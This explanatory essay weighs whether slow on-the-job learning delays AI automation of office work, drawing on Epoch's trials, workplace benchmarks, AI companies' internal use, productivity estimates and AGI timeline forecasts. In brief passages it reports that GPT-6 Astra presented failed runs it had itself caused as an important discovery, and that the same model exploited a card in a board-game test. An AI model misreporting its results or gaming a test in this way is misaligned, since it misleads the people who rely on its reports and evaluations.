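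Epoch then extended the experiment to the rest of the organisation. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The graders used a list of requirements based on the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would consider a task fit to automate only if a model met all of them. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and that none of the work would have been acceptable from an employee without changes.

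In a new round three weeks later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 about 82 percent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A manager who chose between them by benchmark scores could not have known about this gap, which is a good reason to run a pilot first.

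"None on any task" understates what models can do. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. The test therefore consists of tasks that models can't yet do, and if a model masters another, Epoch may just remove that one too. Epoch quickly moved to partly automating chart-making in its own work, which shows what happens at a willing employer once a model is good enough.

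Requiring a model to meet every item on the list also hides progress. If a task has ten requirements, and meeting one doesn't affect the chance of meeting another, a model that meets 65 percent of requirements will meet all ten about once in 74 attempts. At 82 percent it will do so about once in seven attempts, and at 95 percent about three times in five. An employer might see models improve for years while hardly reducing the need for people, and then hand many tasks over to them within a short time. Hong and colleagues expect something like this to happen as models pass the threshold for more tasks.

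The threshold is also strict. Managers often ask employees to revise drafts without concluding that the employees are useless. The people who wrote Epoch's standards were also judging whether AI could do their own jobs. The cost of correcting the remaining faults is what matters to a company, as with the transcripts.

Some of the models' mistakes would be expensive to correct. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. In the November round, the models tended to reuse existing research ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also had trouble picking out the main findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. A model that can't recognise better work will have trouble learning from experience,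 however good its memory is.

The graphic design task comes closest to the problem Patel describes. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one. Nobody had withheld information from the model, since the examples were in its context window, but it missed the pattern that a designer would have seen.

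Other tests try to cover a wider range of work. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) describes a test by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in which popular models scored below 25 percent on tasks from more than 50 industries. A newer test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which models' responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of these workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent. Thirteen of the 18 models tested completed less than 20 percent.

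ORGWorld matters because it includes the unpredictability that Patel thinks makes jobs hard to automate, though only for a day at a time. Given the gap between the models, two companies with equally good managers could run the same trial and reach opposite conclusions about AI if one used Fable 5.2 and the other used a model from the bottom group. Each would be right about the model it tried. The second company's managers would be at fault only if they could have bought the better model but never looked for it.

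### AI companies as their own customers

Companies that develop AI have the most reason to use it, because their staff get new models first, understand them best and can change the tools themselves. In November, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That would come to $600,000 a year over 250 working days, although OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Few finance departments at other companies would let one employee spend this much.

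By September, OpenAI believed it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The second *Research acceleration* post by OpenAI (2026), from November, estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23 percent in March.

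So even at one of the world's most enthusiastic adopters of AI, more than half of these tasks failed or needed help. The researchers also choose which tasks to give to an agent and presumably leave out those they think are hopeless, so agents could probably finish a smaller share of all research tasks alone. Longer tasks need more supervision. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had required at least one human intervention. Agents also did little high-level planning.

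Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Managers can't explain that difference, because the company had the same managers and used much the same models for both kinds of work. The most likely explanation is that monitoring a training run means looking for known signs of trouble, while serving code has to be both correct and very fast on particular hardware.

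Anthropic reports an even steeper rise, with Claude leading over 26 percent of the company's AI research work, up from under 1 percent in February. It is unclear exactly what "leads" means, since a person may still choose the question and check the answer. Figures based on what staff say about their own use of AI also need care. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample and the wording of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

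Both companies sell AI, so they gain from impressive figures about their own use of it. OpenAI's weaker results are more believable, because it gains nothing from reporting that agents fail at three-quarters of an important kind of coding task. OpenAI's leaders were already eager to use AI in March, so a change in managers' attitudes can't explain why the share of unaided tasks doubled by October. The researchers may have become better at giving instructions, and OpenAI may have built better tools, but the models also improved a lot during those months.

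More work by agents doesn't necessarily lead to more science. Among OpenAI researchers who ran experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record in August, rising along with use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But the researchers also had much more computing power by then, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents, as eWeek points out. The supply of chips may limit a company's output even if it has excellent models and eager managers.

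### Why coding went first

Few people dispute that AI has greatly changed programming, which is not true of any other kind of office work. Part of the reason is the clear feedback that Sholto Douglas mentioned, which also helps an agent while it is working. The agent can run the code, read the error message and try again without asking anyone. An agent at an insurance company can't run a test to check whether a customer was treated fairly.

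Code that works can still be bad, however. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding test, reports two scores. The basic score counts solutions that work, while the "tasteful" score also takes account of the quality of the design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results from July, to which the last column adds the ratio of the two:

| Model | Works | Works and is tasteful | Tasteful share of working solutions |
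|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 produced the most working solutions but the fewest tasteful ones. It is the best of the four for an employer who only cares whether the code runs, but the worst if senior programmers have to maintain that code for years. So in programming, as with Patel's podcast clips, it is hard to say in advance what a good result looks like. But working code is worth a lot even when it is ugly, while an ugly advertisement may be worth nothing.

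The second advantage is that much of what an agent needs to know is already in the code, as Amodei told Patel. The third is that programmers can build their own tools. A programmer can often connect an agent to another system in an afternoon, while a claims handler who wants an agent to look up old policies must ask the IT department, which must ask someone else for permission. This is fair evidence for people who blame managers, because coding agents may have spread quickly where workers could reorganise their own work without waiting for a manager.

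The spread of agents to other staff supports that to some extent. According to OpenAI's account of how agents are changing work, the number of people outside software development who use Codex has grown 189-fold at organisations since August 2025, and 12-fold within OpenAI. The growth started from a small base, but it shows that ordinary office workers will take up a tool made for programmers. They often use it to convert data, build small tools or automate a routine, which turns part of their job into programming. That brings the advantages of code to their work, at least where a program can do it.

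But technical use is still most common among engineers, even inside OpenAI, where slow managers are unlikely to be the cause. Either the other departments have less work that suits the agents, or their employees don't know how to describe that work to the agents. The first would be a limit of the technology and the second a lack of ideas among workers, which replacing the managers would not fix.

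Success also depends on task length differently in software than in freelance work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to half. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, that length now doubles about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached up to 27 hours. The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes a professional only 11.5 hours. If freelance projects were like METR's tasks, the best model should complete well over half of them, but the best score is 41.3 percent. The shortfall is smaller than the fame of coding agents might suggest, and a year ago freelance work would have looked much further behind software.

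### Missing context and better models

Someone who thinks the models are good enough could object that these tests are unfair. A new employee at Epoch probably fails some of the same tasks in the first week, before learning what colleagues consider a good research idea, and a model always starts these tests without that knowledge. An employer who spent months collecting examples and corrections might get acceptable work from the same model, as Nicholas Zinner did with slides.

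Patel could accept all of this as support for his view. If Epoch's employees succeed because of what they have learned at Epoch, and a model can't learn the same things by working there, then the missing ability is learning on the job. Epoch could test this by giving the same tasks to people it has just hired. If the new hires did no better than the models, experience would explain most of the gap. If they did much better on their first day, the models must lack something more general, such as judgment.

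Epoch has one result that resembles this experiment. On a task that involved analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not of an employee. A contractor usually knows the trade but not the organisation, so this is what one would expect if the models mainly lacked local knowledge. But this is only one task, and Epoch may expect less of contractors.

The speed of improvement is harder for Patel to explain. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and OpenAI's share of unaided tasks doubled in seven months. None of this required a model to learn from experience at a particular company. Developers released models that were better at almost everything, and many tasks that had seemed to need an experienced person turned out not to. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced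 workers evaluate AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. They also concluded that abilities mostly improve broadly and continuously, with few sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks.

That finding limits how much coding's special features can explain, since models are also improving at work without automatic tests. But Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that a language model could attempt in text, and the Remote Labor Index uses projects that fit into a brief, while Patel's argument is about work that nobody can put in a brief. Models could keep improving generally until they do every well-described task perfectly, and people could still have to do that work.

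Even Mollick, who thinks companies use AI far too little, sees gaps that better management wouldn't close. He tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and called it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He found that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that these weaknesses are now harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. His definition also leaves out dealing with other people, and he notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

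Rapid progress also changes how much blame managers deserve. An architecture firm that tried AI in October 2025 and gave up was probably right, since the best agent could then complete 6 of the 240 freelance projects. A year later, the best model could complete 99. If the firm still relies on its old trial, inertia may now be keeping it from using AI for work that a model could do well.

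## How long a delay slow learning would cause

Even if models learn too slowly to replace employees today, AI could still transform office work soon. The timing depends on how much firms can do with models that don't learn on the job, and on how soon developers can build models that do. Patel now thinks AI itself may shorten the delay by automating AI research before it can do an ordinary job.

### What unchanged models could still do

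Economists often estimate the effect of a new technology by multiplying two numbers:

overall saving ≈ share of costs affected × saving on those costs

Suppose AI cuts the cost of some work by 25 percent, and that work makes up 20 percent of the economy's costs. Total costs then fall by 5 percent. The same people and equipment could produce about 5.3 percent more (1 ÷ 0.95), as long as the people whose time AI saves find something equally useful to do. Spread over ten years, this gain would add about half a percentage point a year to growth, the same as Tyler Cowen's forecast for AI. Once every firm has made the change, the economy would be larger but would grow no faster than before.

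Five percent of a large economy is a lot of money, but it is far from the automation of most office work. The overall saving changes a good deal with the share of costs affected:

| Share of costs affected | 25% saving | 50% saving | 80% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 32% |
| 60% | 15% | 30% | 48% |

The share of work that AI can do also limits how much output can rise. If AI did a fifth of all work for free, output would rise by only 25 percent, because the rest would cost as much as before.

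Slow learning can lower both the share of costs that AI can reduce and the saving on that share. Models that learn slowly can't take over work that depends on local knowledge, and correcting their mistakes reduces the saving on the work they can do. If models that never learn save 25 percent on a fifth of costs, and models that learn would save 50 percent on three-fifths, the economy saves 5 percent of its costs instead of 30 percent for as long as slow learning lasts.

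Nobody knows the real numbers. The economist Daron Acemoglu uses a version of this calculation, known as Hulten's theorem, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his work with a paper by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula but got a very different result because they put in different numbers.

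Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applies the method to models that never improve, much like the thought experiment about stalled progress. Claude examined 100,000 conversations and estimated that it had cut the time for each task by about 80 percent. If the whole American economy adopted such models over ten years, labour productivity would grow an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. About 1.1 points of that correspond to the overall saving in the table, and the rest depends on firms also investing more. Over the ten years, the saving alone would raise output by about 12 percent.

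The saving per task is doubtful. Claude estimated it without counting the time people spent checking or finishing the work elsewhere, and Anthropic notes that randomised trials usually found smaller savings, ranging from 56 percent to a net loss of time. Two months later, Anthropic took account of the tasks Claude fails at, which lowered the extra growth to between 1.0 and 1.2 percent a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. If the gain from the saving alone fell in the same proportions, it would be about 6 to 8 percent over the ten years, not much more than in the example.

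These estimates give some support to Patel's claim that 2025's AI systems would not change the economy more than the internet had. Anthropic's original figure would have returned productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading, and the revised figure is lower than that. The estimates also fit Patel's guess that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. If white-collar pay made up 40 percent of all costs, cutting a quarter of it would save 10 percent of costs, before paying for the AI.

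*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has so far had only a small effect on American productivity, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

The simple formula works less well when AI takes over a large share of work, because AI may then speed up innovation too, and the gains would no longer be one-time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that includes innovation and unemployment. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If slow learning keeps AI from doing that work, the economy could look fairly normal in 2030 instead of growing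 fast enough to double in about five years.

### How long Patel expected the limit to last

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and send the form to the tax authority. Patel gave the same odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person does, in any white-collar work. After six months on the job, an AI video editor would understand a channel and its audience as well as a human editor would.

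Both dates come from rough analogies. Patel thought computer use was about where language had been with GPT-2, and getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years. Patel saw no obvious way to add learning on the job to current models, but noted that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. That comparison makes 2032 possible, but it would support 2030 or 2035 about as well.

Patel therefore expected slow learning to last about seven more years, which is short compared with the roughly forty that American factories took to benefit fully from electricity. But the range around these dates was very wide. Developers had been increasing the computing power used for training more than fourfold every year, and Patel thought they couldn't keep this up after 2030. If AGI had not arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year would fall sharply, and the world might look fairly normal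 into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

### What copies could learn from each other

Patel expected the value of models to jump once they stopped learning slowly. Copies of a model could work in different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, so one AI would in effect learn every job at once. In June 2025, Patel thought such an AI might quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

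The insurance company example shows why pooling could matter. If a certain kind of fraud appears once in 100,000 claims, a person who settles 10 claims a day for 250 days a year would see it about once in 40 years. A thousand copies of a model, working at the same pace, would see it about 25 times in their first year, and every copy could learn to recognise it.

Another thousand copies of an AI model would mostly see the same kinds of fraud again. By December 2025, Patel expected such diminishing returns and doubted that the millionth AI consultant would see anything important that the others had missed. Patel also no longer expected one company to solve continual learning and dominate the market, because the first version would be limited and competitors would soon copy and improve it. Patel compared this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers were still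 improving five years later. Patel thought a first version of continual learning would probably appear in 2026 and human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years, or until about 2031 to 2036.

This was only a partial reversal, since Patel had predicted in June that a "broken early version" would come first. The newest models' ability to improve at Epoch AI's board game could be such a version, although they improve by using notes and summaries.

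Patel's account of what makes workers valuable also weakens the case for pooling what copies learn. If an editor is valuable mostly for knowing one host's taste, what copies learn on other podcasts would be of little use. Pooling works best for knowledge that many employers share, which a developer can already train into a model once for everybody. Some of the most useful lessons would also be confidential, and an insurer may refuse to let a supplier share them with its competitors. Copies that learned on the job would still be very valuable, but much of the benefit might stay with each employer.

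### From checkable research to general AI

In both of those essays, Patel assumed that people would have to solve continual learning. Some people who expected rapid progress had a different plan. They thought developers could train models on large numbers of practice tasks until they became superhuman AI researchers, and then let a million copies work out how to learn from experience. In December 2025, Patel called this "super implausible", for roughly these reasons:

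1. People have tried for most of a century to find the algorithm for general intelligence.
2. A researcher who is going to find it should have at least a child's ability to learn.
3. Models trained on practice tasks don't have that ability.
4. So they won't find it, however many copies there are.

Patel added that developers' behaviour suggested they didn't believe in the plan. He argued that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so a company that pays to teach a model this skill must expect its models to go on learning poorly. That inference is weak, because the company may want something to sell while its research continues.

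Eleven months later, in November 2026, Patel argued for much the same plan:

1. AI makes very fast progress on problems where it can check its results, as it has in mathematics.
2. AI research also has results that a computer can check.
3. So AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, even if it is still worse than people at most other work.
4. Automated research will then fit many years of progress into one.
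5. Better learning methods tend to work in many fields at once.
6. So AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

The main change is that Patel no longer thinks a researcher needs a child's ability to learn. Patel's counterexample was mathematics. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, though it still couldn't edit videos well. Patel also cited METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

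Patel acknowledged the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful new questions in mathematics. But Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe produces better models and don't need a theory of why it works. For example, Sholto Douglas believes that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by using already known ideas. AI that kept trying combinations of known ideas might find many more inventions like it.

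The claim that narrow ability leads to general ability also relies on past examples. As Patel told critics later that month, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming, and these models became useful much more widely. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. If that happens, a model that can't edit videos could help to build one that can.

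### Whether learning has a good test

Cindy Wu, whose criticism Patel answered, objected that somebody has to define a measure before AI can improve on it. Wu thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning fuzzy ideas into targets that a model can't meet by cheating. Such cheating is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

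Patel replied that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, time how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or see whether a model that has read only texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. As for data, Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, had compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most improvements in public data came from filtering it and generating more of it, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields.

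The reply is convincing for general ability but less so for learning on the job. Models have become far better at predicting text since GPT-3 and still can't do the work of Patel's editors. The video game test is closer to what Patel needs. Epoch AI's board game shows that researchers can build such a test, and also how it can go wrong. Epoch had to ban a card that GPT-6 Astra exploited, and people noticed the problem because they knew what the test was for. An automated researcher that optimized only for the score might have counted the exploit as a success.

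Testing also takes time. If the goal is an AI that becomes a good editor after six months with one client, a direct test takes six months. A million automated researchers could run many such tests at once but couldn't shorten them. To get results sooner, they would have to test in games or simulated offices and hope that whatever improves learning there also improves it in a real office.

### Why others expect a longer wait

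Nathan Lambert expects models to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he argues that this will make experiments much easier but won't make models "dramatically different in nature". If learning on the job requires a new kind of model, as Steven Byrnes believes, faster engineering may help less than Patel expects.

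Arvind Narayanan points out that many software teams already let AI write nearly all of their code but still need people and deliver new features only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the necessary but hard-to-define work in between. Patel could answer that AI research has clearer goals than software for customers, but somebody still has to decide which experiments should get scarce computing power.

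The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that the feedback would be strong enough even if AI did all the research by itself. He estimates that the loop, in which better AI produces still better AI, would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A simple version of the arithmetic shows what this would mean. If every gain leads to a further gain r times as large, one unit of progress eventually becomes

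1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. At r = 1 the loop sustains itself. A loop 5 times too weak has an r of 0.2 and turns one unit of progress into 1.25, and a loop 10 times too weak turns it into about 1.11. AI would then speed up research somewhat, but nothing would run away. Naam wrote in September, before METR's report on Anthropic, and he thinks that better data could change the estimate.

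Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has similar doubts. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Such an explosion would require AI to get many times more progress out of a roughly fixed supply of chips and real data, and Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it could. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

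Erdil's forecast used to be later. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, from April 2025, Erdil expected AI to do everything that people can do remotely by around 2045. Erdil argued that people underestimate jobs because they notice only the most visible task. Booking flights, for example, takes up little of a travel agent's time, so automating it would leave most of the job. Erdil also thought then that AI was very far from being able to play any new video game it was given. By November 2026, Erdil expected AI to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, within a year.

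Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took the other side in the debate. He put the chance of such an explosion at more than 50 percent, and expected current limits, such as the amount of data models need, to "melt away" once AI did all the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's forecasts. All of the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

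These forecasts change quickly. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought forward his median date for automated coding by over a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the group's best-known work, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. They later raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

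| Forecast | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Learning on the job as well as a person, even odds | 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | About 2031 to 2036 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Everything that people can do remotely | About 2045 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation, median | 2040 |
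| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work, 35 to 65 percent | Before 2028 |

None of these forecasters expects slow learning to hold AI back for generations. Even Erdil's median is only 14 years away, and people at both ends of the range have moved their dates earlier. The forecasts differ partly because they predict different things.

### Four combinations of learning and reorganisation

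The forecasts give dates when AI will be able to do the work, but firms may take longer to use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also distinguishes between when AI gains an ability and when it affects the world. How long a delay slow learning causes therefore depends on how long firms take to reorganise.

Suppose that fast learning means AI that learns like a good employee by 2030, four years from now, and slow learning means 2040, using Erdil's date for full automation as a stand-in. Fast reorganisation takes two years, about as long as Amodei allows for revenue to follow very capable AI. Slow reorganisation takes 20 years, which is still less than the 30 that Cowen expects for government, healthcare and education. If firms can prepare while they wait for better models, the two periods overlap and the longer one sets the delay. If they can start only once the capable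 AI exists, the periods add up. The automation of most office work would then take this long from the end of 2026:

| | Reorganisation takes 2 years | Reorganisation takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by 2030 | 4 to 6 years | 20 to 24 years |
| Learning by 2040 | 14 to 16 years | 20 to 34 years |

If firms reorganise quickly, slow learning delays AI's effect on the economy by ten years. If they reorganise slowly, slow learning adds between zero and ten years to the delay, depending on how much of the reorganising they can do in advance.

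If models learn fast and firms reorganise fast, the economy could resemble Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, though perhaps a few years later than 2030. Shortages of chips and electricity might then hold it back more than models or managers do.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect something closer to fast learning with slow reorganisation. They believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening but will affect growth with "long and variable lags". They think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes work by Imas and others that distinguishes AI that is competent at single tasks from AI that can coordinate work within a firm. AI that could coordinate work might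 also do much of the reorganising, so 20 years may be too long for ordinary offices, though it is more plausible where the law requires a licensed person or a long trial.

Mollick's advice would help most if models learn slowly but firms reorganise fast. Firms would redesign their work around models that have to rely on notes and instructions, and could make most of the savings in the first table within a few years. Those savings would also grow as developers kept releasing generally better models. The economic change could match the internet's well before 2040, even though jobs that depend on months of local experience would still need people.

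If both models and managers are slow, AI would spread about as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, and most office work might not be automated until 2046 or later. The small effects that Carollo and colleagues found fit this case but aren't evidence for it over the others, because even in the fastest case, most of the effect would come after 2026.
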